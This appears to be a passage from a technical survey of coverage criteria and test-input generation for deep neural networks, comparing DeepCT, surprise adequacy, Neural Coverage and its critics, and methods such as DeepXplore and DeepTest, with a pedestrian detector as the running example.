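A network may handle two features correctly when they appear separately but fail when they appear together. Combinatorial testing addresses this problem in ordinary software by trying combinations of settings, and DeepCT applies it to the neurons within a layer. The tester chooses a group size t. A layer with m neurons has C(m, t) groups of that size, where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t things out of m. Each group has 2ᵗ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, so coverage can be computed as:

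combinations that the tests produce / (C(m, t) × 2ᵗ)

In the example, the first layer has one group of two neurons, with four possible combinations of active and inactive states. The test (1, 0) produces active–inactive and the test (1, 1) produces inactive–active, so together they cover 50% of the combinations. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about two million combinations for groups of two (t = 2) and 1.3 billion for groups of three (t = 3), so larger groups soon become impractical.

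DeepPath (2019) measures coverage over paths, which are sequences of connected neurons in successive layers. A state path also records which of those neurons are active. As Guo and colleagues describe it, a test covers a state path if it produces exactly those active and inactive states along the path. Coverage is the share of possible state paths that the tests cover, and the tester chooses how many layers a path spans.

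With the third neuron included, the example has two paths, h₁ to h₃ and h₂ to h₃, with four states each. For the test (1, 0), h₁ and h₃ are active and h₂ is not. For (1, 1), only h₂ is active. Each test covers one state of each path, so together they cover four of the eight states, or 50%. No set of tests could reach 100%, because h₃ cannot be active while h₁ is zero. Ordinary programs also contain paths that no input can trigger, but an engineer can often see why from the code.

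If a path spans the whole network and the tester records every neuron at once, there are too many possible paths to test. Sun and colleagues discuss one such criterion, safety coverage, which requires a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons across the network. A network of just 52 neurons, the size of LeNet-1, could have up to 4.5 quadrillion patterns.

Neuron Path Coverage, from 2022, uses a method from research on explaining networks to find the neurons that contributed most to a decision, and connects them into critical decision paths. This avoids having to list every path through the network. Testers can then measure how many of these critical paths the tests use, or how thoroughly the tests vary the activations along them. The method requires the network's weights, whereas most other criteria need only the activations.

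### Surprise adequacy and surprise coverage

Networks tend to make more mistakes on images unlike those they were trained on. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, therefore measure how far a network's response to a test image differs from its responses to the training images. An image's activation trace is the list of activations it causes in a chosen set of neurons. The surprise adequacy of a test image is a number that measures how unusual its trace is.

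They calculate it in two ways. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one. It places a bell-shaped curve K on each training trace, takes the average height of these curves at the new trace, and then takes the negative logarithm, so that a rare trace gets a high value:

f(x) = average of K(trace of x − trace of xᵢ) over all training images xᵢ

likelihood-based surprise = −log f(x)

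The distance-based version compares two distances. Distance a runs from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network assigns to the same class. Distance b runs from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class:

distance-based surprise = a / b

A high value suggests that the image lies far from its own class relative to the gap between classes.

Suppose the example network tells pedestrians from background and answers "pedestrian" when h₁ is larger than h₂. Its training set contained two images, a pedestrian with the trace (2, 0) and a background image with the trace (0, 2), which fits the ranges used above. The test (1, 0) has the trace (1, 0), so the network calls it a pedestrian. Distance a is 1 and distance b is √8, or about 2.83, so the surprise is 1/2.83, or about 0.35. The network calls the test (1, 1) background, and its surprise is also about 0.35.

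Surprise coverage then applies to the whole set of tests. The tester sets an upper limit U, divides the values from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and counts:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one test) / n

With U = 1 and four buckets, both tests fall between 0.25 and 0.5, so surprise coverage is 25%. The test (3, 0) has a surprise of 0.79 and raises coverage to 50%. To reach 100%, the tester would need one image that closely resembles the training data and another of medium surprise. Kim and colleagues intended this, because they want tests that range from familiar to strange. The buckets stop at U because surprise has no natural maximum and an extremely surprising image may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

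The tester chooses the layer as well as U and n. The likelihood-based version also needs a width for the curves and a rule for dropping neurons whose activations hardly vary. Yuan and colleagues found U and n awkward to tune separately, so they replaced them with a single bucket width.

The distance-based version only suits classification. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, and Kim and colleagues use only the likelihood-based version for such networks. A pedestrian detector assigns classes to rectangles rather than to the whole image, and it may find several rectangles in one image, so the tester would first have to decide which one the image's surprise refers to.

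Both versions are slow because they compare every test with the whole training set. For a million ImageNet images and the roughly 27,560 neurons that Yuan and colleagues count in ResNet-50, one test would take more than 27 billion subtractions if the trace included every neuron. Yuan and colleagues report that distance-based surprise took over 12 hours for one set of ImageNet tests. A later version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a trace lies from the average trace of its class, allowing for how the activations vary together. It avoids the comparison with every training image but stores a table of all pairs of neurons for each class. With 1,000 classes and every ResNet-50 neuron included, the tables would hold about 760 billion numbers, or three terabytes at four bytes each.

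### Coverage of the inputs alone

A car maker that buys a detector from a supplier may not have access to its activations. Of the criteria in Guo and colleagues' survey, 73.4% need the activations, and another 13.9% need both the activations and the weights or gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the weights or inputs). The remaining 12.7% need none of these.

Input distribution coverage, from 2023, belongs to this last group. It is meant to measure how many of the combinations of features in the training images also occur in the tests. Testers of ordinary software would get the features from the specification, but images don't have a specification. The method therefore trains a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each training image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. Each number should represent some feature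 of the images, such as brightness or the position of an object.

The tester then discards numbers that carry only noise, divides the range of each remaining number into sections, and applies combinatorial testing. With d numbers, k sections and groups of size t, the formula is:

input distribution coverage = (feasible combinations of sections that the tests reach) / (all feasible combinations)

If d numbers are each divided into k sections and taken t at a time, there are at most C(d, t) × kᵗ combinations. For example, ten numbers with four sections each, taken in pairs, give 720. An out-of-distribution detector filters the tests before coverage is computed, so that random noise cannot raise it.

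This calculation uses only the test images and the autoencoder, and it produces a percentage. Two pedestrian detectors therefore get the same result from the same tests, even if one is much worse. The method works for any type of network, and training the autoencoder takes most of the computation. The tester must choose the sections and the group size, and must also trust that the autoencoder has learned the features that matter. It may not have learned to represent a pedestrian 20 pixels tall, because a figure that small has very little effect on how well the whole image is reconstructed.

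Test suite Instance Space Adequacy, from 2024, also works without examining the inside of the network, using driving scenarios instead. It identifies the scenario features that most affect safety and uses them to place all scenarios on a two-dimensional map. One of its measures is the share of the map's area that the tests span. It chooses the features using data about safety outcomes, which an autoencoder does not use.

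### The eight requirements behind Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues treat the layer, rather than the neuron, as the smallest unit of computation, because the neurons in a layer process the features of an image together. To illustrate this, they gave three networks the same two-neuron layer and trained them on the same digits, two to generate images and one to classify them. The two neurons' activations, plotted against each other, form a single cloud in one of the generators but separate clusters in the classifier. A criterion that measures only each neuron's range could easily miss this difference.

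They use this to derive eight requirements for a coverage criterion. The first four concern what the criterion should measure, and the other four make it practical to use.

1. It should describe a neuron's output as a continuous value. With a threshold of 0, activations of 0.01 and 100 both count simply as active.
2. It should take account of correlations between neurons, since neurons in a layer often rise and fall together, much as the statements inside an "if" block run together.
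3. It should describe how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, because that distribution reflects how the network represents its inputs.
4. It should respond to density, meaning how often outputs fall in each region. In the surprise example, the trace (2, 2) would be unlike either training image. Boundary coverage would not notice it, because both values are within their ranges.
5. It should be able to use the training data, which shaped the network's behaviour in the first place.
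6. It should work as a series of matrix operations, which graphics processors carry out very quickly. In the published code for earlier criteria, the coverage calculation took up over 80% of the testing time. Rewriting it in matrix form made it more than 100 times faster.
7. It should allow cheap updates. Test generators add images a few at a time, and the cost of each addition should not grow with the number of earlier tests or training images.
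8. It should have no settings for the tester to choose, because results depend heavily on them and there is little guidance on choosing them.

Neural Coverage (NLC) is the criterion that Yuan and colleagues designed to meet their own list. They use the covariance of each pair of neurons i and j in a layer, which measures how the two vary together over the tests:

cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

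The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. For a neuron paired with itself, it is the variance, which measures how widely the activation spreads. A layer with m neurons thus has a covariance matrix of m × m numbers. NLC adds up their absolute values, divides by m², and sums the results over all layers:

NLC = Σ over layers of (1 / m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

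In the first layer of the example, the tests (1, 0) and (1, 1) give the traces (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both neurons have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.25. The absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1, so NLC is 1/4 = 0.25. Adding the test (3, 0), with the trace (3, 2), raises NLC to 0.89, because the new trace lies far from the others.

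Running (1, 0) a second time instead would lower the result to 0.22, because the traces would be more concentrated. A coverage measure that falls when the tester adds tests would be confusing, so Yuan and colleagues update the recorded value only when it would increase.

The formula meets the first two requirements directly, through the variances and covariances. For the distribution, Yuan and colleagues show that the covariance matrix describes how to stretch and rotate a round cloud of random points to match the layer's outputs. The matrix captures density only indirectly, through changes in the spread. In their example, adding a few outliers in a gap between clusters raises the sum of the matrix from 13.2 to 13.4, while adding a new cluster raises it to 14.6.

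The tester can fill the matrix from the training data first and then record how much the tests add. For updates, it is enough to keep the number of earlier images n₁, their mean trace μ₁ and their covariance matrix Σ₁. A new batch with n₂, μ₂ and Σ₂ gives:

Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂) / (n₁ + n₂) + n₁n₂(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ / (n₁ + n₂)²

The last term is a matrix of the products of all pairs of differences between the two means. The calculation does not require the earlier images.

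Yuan and colleagues timed the criteria on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet. NLC took 4.4 seconds. Neuron, boundary, strong activation and top-k coverage took 2.3 to 3.6 seconds. Top-k patterns and the likelihood- and distance-based versions of surprise coverage took between 37 seconds and just over seven minutes.

NLC has no maximum and is not a percentage, so a tester cannot set a target such as 80% and stop there. The same CIFAR-10 test images raised NLC by 1.03 for a ResNet and by 403.95 for a VGG network, so a tester can use it to compare sets of tests on one network but not to compare networks.

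### Convolutional networks and transformers

Networks that process camera images, including the YOLO family that SMIRK's detector belongs to, are mostly convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter moves across the image and produces an output at every position. The tester can treat each position as a neuron, or combine the outputs from all positions and treat the filter as one neuron.

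Researchers count the neurons in a network differently. Ma and colleagues count 94,059 in ResNet-50, while Yuan and colleagues count 26,570 for CIFAR-10 and 27,560 for ImageNet. The latter two counts differ by 990, exactly the difference between 10 and 1,000 output classes, even though ImageNet photographs are far larger, so Yuan and colleagues seem to count one neuron per filter regardless of image size. Coverage percentages from different tools may not be comparable even for the same network and images.

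Once that decision is made, most of the criteria also apply to convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues computed their criteria on large convolutional networks, and Sun and colleagues report sign-sign coverage above 90% on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Filter coverage, a criterion specific to convolutional networks, is the share of filters that the tests activate. A filter counts as active if more than half of its outputs are positive for at least one test.

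Coverage is harder to compute for transformers. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and calculates attention weights that determine how much each piece influences the others. Each neuron has a separate output for every piece, so the tester again has to decide how to combine them. The sign of a neuron's output is also less useful, because many transformers replace ReLU with smoother functions that have no clear point at which a neuron switches off. Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on convolutional classifiers, an image generator and an older type of language network, but not on a transformer.

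Guo and colleagues list only one criterion made for transformers, MNCOVER, from 2022. Like multisection coverage, it divides the values seen in training into equal sections. It does this for both word representations and the attention weights between pairs of words. Masks exclude words and pairs that matter little to the result. MNCOVER was designed for language, so a tester who wanted to use it on a camera network would have to replace the words with image patches and work out new masks.

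## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A tester might raise the coverage of a pedestrian detector in the hope that the added images will reveal more of its mistakes, or at least be more varied than the old ones. The tester might also hope that retraining on those images will improve the detector, or that high coverage indicates a robust network, one whose answers do not change when someone alters an image slightly. Researchers have tested all of these ideas, with different results.

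The results also depend on what each research group chose to count as a fault, because a network has no faulty line of code to find.

### Full coverage from two images

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% neuron coverage with two images on LeNet-1, a small digit-recognition network. At a threshold of 0, most images activate all of its neurons. They kept finding errors as they generated more images, even though neuron coverage was already at its maximum and could no longer guide the testing.

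They counted an error whenever several networks trained for the same task disagreed about an image. This saves labelling, but they found it misses images that all the networks get wrong in the same way and flags some correct answers as errors.

They also proposed a stricter criterion, which checks combinations of two neurons in one layer and one in the next. On average over three LeNet networks, 550 generated images reached 98.5% neuron coverage but only 31% coverage under the stricter criterion, and 483 caused disagreements. But the program that generated the images also searched directly for disagreements, so the number of disagreements is weak evidence for the criterion.

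### Mistakes on natural images

Researchers who propose a coverage criterion have mostly validated it with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, object that such images are mostly unrealistic. A criterion may respond to them without responding to mistakes on natural images. They cite earlier studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images, but a positive one when the tests included adversarial examples.

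In their own experiments, they grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault. If a detector misses the same man in 40 similar images, it makes 40 mistakes, probably for one reason. To form the groups, they used a separate image network, VGG-16, to describe each misclassified image by 512 numbers. They added the correct class and the class that the tested network had chosen, compressed the list, and ran a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. A 12-layer network made 2,880 mistakes on the training and test images of CIFAR-10, and these formed 187 groups.

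To check whether the mistakes in a group had a common cause, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the group, then tested it on the other 15%. For the ten largest groups, the 12-layer network got an average of 66.6% of these held-out images right, compared with 27.7% of the images in other groups. The groups are therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, substitute for faults.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and computed each set's coverage, number of faults and diversity. Their main diversity measure, geometric diversity, treats the VGG-16 numbers for each image as a vector and computes the volume that the vectors span. Similar images have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so they span little volume. Unlike coverage, geometric diversity can be computed without running the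 tested network.

The table gives the lowest and highest Spearman rank correlations over the five sizes for the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, for LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, and for LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

| Measure | Lowest correlation with faults | Highest correlation with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of the VGG-16 numbers | 0.03 | 0.34 |
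| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | −0.25 | 0.30 |

Geometric diversity was the most consistent measure. By contrast, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults on LeNet-1 went from −0.30 with 100 images to 0.32 with 200. Only two of the 20 correlations for neuron coverage were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But three of the five correlations for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 were significant, so coverage is sometimes related to faults.

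The relationship is weak even for geometric diversity. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.25 for about 6%. The relationship also depends on grouping the mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers without grouping them, and found no significant correlation with either diversity or coverage.

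The diversity measure and the fault groups both use numbers from VGG-16, which could build in some correlation between them. As a partial check, the study clustered all the test images, including those the network got right, and compared the number of these clusters in each set with its number of faults. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none of the positive ones was significant. The study also reports that coverage does not correlate with the diversity of natural images, so a tester cannot rely on coverage to show how varied the tests are.

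In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues showed that raising neuron coverage can make generated images less natural, and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection, according to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026).

### Robust networks and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. They ran each dataset's standard test images through its networks and compared the resulting coverage with two measures of robustness, rather than with a count of faults.

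The CLEVER score estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change, so a high score indicates robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a low value indicates robustness. Dong and colleagues used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score, so networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

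These results show that higher coverage on the same images is not a good reason for a car maker to choose one detector over another. They leave open whether a test set with higher coverage finds more mistakes in a given network, because the networks varied while the test images stayed the same.

Dong and colleagues measured how much the adversarial examples raised the test set's coverage, and compared this with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, which had a negative correlation on CIFAR-10. All the retraining used adversarial examples, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding ordinary images, such as photographs of pedestrians. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite another study in which retraining on inputs that improved coverage did not make networks more robust to attacks.

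Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, may produce a practically new network. They also cite research showing that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide into regions. If so, a search can find them without reaching new regions.

The correlations for the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite sign to those for LeNet and VGG, so results from one architecture may not apply to a detector that uses another.

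### The evidence for Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues agree that the older criteria are poor guides to test quality. They did not know the true diversity of a test set, so they evaluated NLC on sets whose diversity they could rank. They added slight random noise to copies of 100 test images to make one set as large as the standard test set and another ten times as large. They ranked the standard test set as the most diverse because its images show thousands of different things, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one.

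NLC reproduced this ranking for all three image classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ResNet with CIFAR-10, the real images raised NLC by 1.03 over its value on the training data, the larger set of copies by 0.47 and the smaller set by 0.05. Most of the older criteria gave the larger set of copies the highest coverage. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 percentage points with the real images and by 4.54 with the larger set, so it responded more to the number of images than to their variety. On a network that generates images, 3,200 inputs from all ten CIFAR-10 classes gave a higher NLC than 16,000 inputs from five classes (654 against 281).

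To test fault detection, Yuan and colleagues counted adversarial examples as faults and expected a set of them to score higher on coverage than ordinary test images. This held for NLC. On ResNet, the test images added 1.0 to NLC, while adversarial examples from two standard attacks added 2.4 and 22.9. Boundary and strong activation coverage were also higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, but neuron coverage was lower.

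They suspected that some criteria were responding to the distortion and not to the errors, so they distorted 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept the changes small enough that the network's answers stayed the same. They thought this set should score above zero but below the full test set, which is ten times larger and contains images that the network gets wrong. NLC was the only criterion that always gave this result.

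Their strongest evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly changes images and keeps the changes that look useful. The program started from 1,000 test images and changed their brightness, contrast, position, size, angle or texture. It kept a changed image if coverage rose and the change was within set limits, while the random baseline kept every image. A run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. A changed image counted as a fault if ResNet misclassified it.

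| Guide | CIFAR-10: faults / images kept | ImageNet: faults / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC produced the most faults on both datasets. Its images also scored best on two standard measures of how natural they look, and on ImageNet its faults covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random changes. Neuron coverage found far fewer faults than random changes, but a larger share of the images it kept were faults (59% against 47% on CIFAR-10). It could therefore help a tester who is short of people to inspect the results, but not one who is short of computing time.

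These figures count images rather than the causes of the faults. The program could change the same image repeatedly, so many faults may come from the same few photographs. Grouping the faults as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did might reduce NLC's lead. The limits on how much an image could change did not apply to the random baseline, but they did apply to the other criteria, which still found fewer faults than NLC.

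### Objections to Neural Coverage

Kim and colleagues presented their critique at ICSE 2026, a leading software-engineering conference. Two of them had helped design surprise adequacy, one of NLC's competitors. Kim and colleagues accept that the fuzzing experiment was properly designed, but object to NLC's formula and to the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as the truth.

Some researchers argue that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests. A coverage score based on the variance of a neuron's activations does not meet this requirement. Suppose that two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two tests.

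Yuan and colleagues' rule of recording only increases prevents this, but it makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the value reaches 100 and stays there when +5 and −5 are added. If +5 and −5 come first, the value is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of image order by shuffling the standard test images 20 times and computing NLC for three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. Without shuffling, repeated runs gave identical values, so a tester can make the figure repeatable by recording the order. These gaps are small compared with those in the diversity experiment, where the real images always scored more than twice as high as the noisy copies. They matter when a tester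 is comparing similar test sets or checking whether a few extra images have added anything.

NLC has no maximum, and Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise it as high as they can, because no amount of testing can currently eliminate a network's errors. Kim and colleagues accept that this works for a program that generates tests, but say it doesn't work for a developer who needs a target.

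Another objection is that adding up the covariances hides how the neurons are related. For example, a layer might have three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one case, the only nonzero covariances are 1 between neurons 1 and 2 and 1 between neurons 2 and 3. In the other, the only nonzero covariance is 2, between neurons 1 and 3. Each covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the entries add up to 16 in both cases and NLC is 16/9, or about 1.78.

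Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix, which reflects the volume of the cloud of activations and gives 56 and 48 here. The determinant takes more computation, and they concede that it would not solve the problems of order and the missing maximum. It would also be zero for any layer in which even one neuron never varies.

NLC is meant to reflect every layer, but in one study the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset tested. The study recommends reporting each layer separately.

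### The dispute over the rankings

Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage, diversity and fault detection differ. A test set made up only of rare cases may find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested. In their view, giving such a set low coverage should not count against a criterion.

Kim and colleagues tested the ranking that places harmlessly distorted images below the ordinary test set. They used DeepCrime, a tool some of them had developed, which creates faulty versions of a network, called mutants, by introducing mistakes that developers typically make. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals a difference between the mutant and the original. Of 101 mutants on CIFAR-10, the ordinary images killed 44 and the distorted images 46. The difference is tiny, and Kim and colleagues don't say that they limited the distorted set to 1,000 images, as Yuan and colleagues had.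 Still, the result suggests that distorted images can be useful tests even if the network classifies them correctly, perhaps because they lie closer to the point where its answer would change.

To measure diversity, they compared the distribution of neuron activations over the full CIFAR-10 test set with the distribution over noisy copies of 100 images. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same. The divergence averaged 0.00006 when they chose the 100 images at random and 0.011 when all 100 came from one cluster of similar images. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 random images retain most of the diversity of the full set.

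The ranking therefore depends on how diversity is defined, but a safety engineer may still prefer Yuan and colleagues' view. A hundred road scenes can produce the same average activations as 10,000 without including a child on crutches, and adding noise to them will not change that.

Kim and colleagues propose comparing criteria on nested test sets, where each set contains the previous one, and on real or deliberately introduced faults. Such comparisons take a lot of work because most criteria come with their own software. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs many criteria through one command. It supports neuron coverage and four of its variants, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, a measure of how well tests cover the boundaries between classes, and two kinds of mutation score. It stores intermediate results for reuse and records the settings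 and computing time of each run.

ADEPT could make it easier to check whether coverage rises with the number of mutants killed. Kao and colleagues describe how the tool works but report no such experiments, so it has not yet produced evidence for preferring any one criterion. The tool works only with networks built in Keras and does not include NLC, but developers can add more measures.

### Using a coverage figure in a safety assessment

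If a supplier reports that its tests of a pedestrian detector reached 85% multisection coverage, a safety assessor cannot convert that figure into a rate of missed pedestrians. Coverage is calculated without checking the detector's outputs against the correct answers, so the tests could reach 85% even if the detector missed every child in the images.

The figure is more useful for finding gaps in the tests of one fixed version of the network. If the tests never reach some of the activations seen in training, the supplier can look up the training images that produced them. If most of those images show people at dusk, the tests probably need more dusk scenes. If the images have nothing recognisable in common, the supplier can't tell from the gap which scenes to add.

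A supplier can also use coverage to generate difficult images. The assessor should ask how many distinct faults the images revealed and whether those faults could occur on the road. Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing results support using NLC this way, but only for image classifiers. The experiments described here used digits, clothes, small photographs and ImageNet pictures, and did not test detectors that have to find a distant pedestrian in a road scene. A supplier that relies on coverage for such a detector would need to repeat the comparison on its own network, using random changes as the baseline and counting distinct faults.

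## Generating test inputs and judging the answers

A tester who wants new images for a pedestrian detector can photograph more streets, alter existing photographs or have a program draw new scenes. Each image also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the detector's answer is right. For the braking line, the tester could judge this from the requirement. For a photograph, usually only a person can say where the pedestrians are, and labelling them takes far longer than running the network, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Testers can get around it by comparing answers with each other, which avoids labelling every image, or by using scenes whose contents they already know.

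### Comparing several networks

Differential testing means running several systems on the same input and looking for disagreements. If three detectors process the same image and only one finds a pedestrian, at least one of them is wrong. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes this method as a pseudo-oracle. It can reveal a mistake without supplying the right answer.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, wrote a program that searches for disagreements. It starts from an image x that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image so as to raise this score:

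Σ over k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. Raising the first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, while the second term pushes network j away from it. In the last term, fₙ is the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so the search also raises neuron coverage. The tester balances the terms by setting λ₁ and λ₂.

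Suppose three networks rate an image as "pedestrian" with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the program has picked the third. With λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term left out, the score is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.85. If a darker version of the image gives 0.88, 0.79 and 0.40, the score rises to 1.27. The program uses the networks' gradients to find which change raises the score fastest, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats until the networks disagree.

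Unrestricted changes could turn the photograph into noise, so Pei and colleagues allow only a few kinds, such as brightening or darkening the whole image evenly, covering one small rectangle, or adding tiny black patches that resemble dirt on the lens. From 2,000 starting images, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three steering networks. Pei and colleagues warn that many of these disagreements can share one cause, as in Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing.

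The method needs at least two networks for the same task, and they must differ enough for the search to find inputs on which they disagree. When the training sets of two versions of a small digit-recognition network differed by one image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. The search also misses mistakes that all the networks share, which Sekhon and Fleming describe. Such mistakes could arise, for example, if every detector were trained on photographs with too few people in wheelchairs.

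### Changes that should not alter the answer

Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the right answer, then checks whether the network's answer changes as predicted. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that the sine of −0.7 is the same number with the opposite sign, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. For a pedestrian detector, mirroring the image should mirror the rectangles it draws around pedestrians, and darkening the image slightly should leave them where they are.

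Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks from a Udacity competition that calculate a steering angle from camera images. They altered road images in nine ways, including blurring, small rotations, artificial fog and artificial rain, none of which should change the steering angle much. They count an error when a network breaks this rule:

(θ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ is the human driver's steering angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester still needs one human steering angle per original image but can reuse it for every altered version.

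The number of errors depends heavily on λ. With λ = 1, fog produced 9,018 errors and rain 6,133. With λ = 10, fog produced 2,801 and rain 63. Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, which is fairly lenient. They scale the angles so that the maximum of 25 degrees equals 1, and one of the networks has an MSE of 0.06. If the MSE uses the same scale, that network can be wrong by nearly 14 degrees before the rule counts an error.

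At this setting they counted 6,339 errors, checked them by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the errors came from a single network's response to fog, so the total is a poor measure of the number of separate faults. Retraining one network with artificial fog and rain cut its error on other foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. Those images came from the same recording and had the same kind of fog, which made the test fairly easy.

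Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain with Photoshop filters, and they concede that real rain also depends on the position of the sun and the size and angle of the drops. DeepRoad instead used a trained generative network to change the weather. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), this gives better images but requires training the generator first. The rule can also be wrong. Thick fog may completely hide a person 80 metres away, and a detector given that image is then right to report nobody.

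### Scenes with known contents

A simulator stores the position of every figure in the scene, so a program can calculate the correct rectangle for each image. The tester can also move a pedestrian half a metre or change the walking speed without staging the scene again.

Tian and colleagues describe earlier work by Abdessalem and colleagues, who searched for critical scenarios for a system that warns drivers about pedestrians who are hard to see, such as people walking in the dark. That search tested the warning logic on sensor data that other software had already processed, so it did not test whether a network could recognise the pedestrians.

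### One search, step by step

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that changes latent vectors instead of pixels. A latent vector is a list of numbers from which a generative network produces an image, and a small change to it can alter the object's pose, colour or style. The search could be applied to a classifier that tells pedestrians from other objects.

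1. **Seed.** The program draws an image of a pedestrian from a latent vector and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the program discards the image.
2. **Mutation.** It makes 25 variants of the vector by adding random noise, multiplied by a step size δ.
3. **Validity check.** From the second round on, it takes any number outside the range observed during the generator's training and moves it back to the limit, to avoid unrealistic images.
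4. **Execution.** It draws an image from each vector and runs the classifier on all of them.
5. **Scoring.** It subtracts the highest score of any other class from the score for "pedestrian". With 0.70 for "pedestrian" and 0.20 for "litter bin", the result is 0.50. A result below zero means that the classifier no longer answers "pedestrian", and the search ends.
6. **Selection.** Otherwise the program keeps the ten variants with the lowest results. It makes 15 new ones by joining part of one vector to part of another and adding noise, then returns to step 3. If the best result has not changed since the last round, it doubles δ. It gives up after 250 rounds.

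A fuzzer like the one in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is simpler, because it keeps any random change that raises coverage and stays within set limits. The search above keeps variants that bring the classifier closer to an error, such as one that lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.10, even if the classifier still labels them correctly. DeepXplore calculates the direction of each change instead of trying changes at random, but it needs the network's weights to do so. The search by Maryam and colleagues needs only the output scores, which a supplier may be more willing to share.

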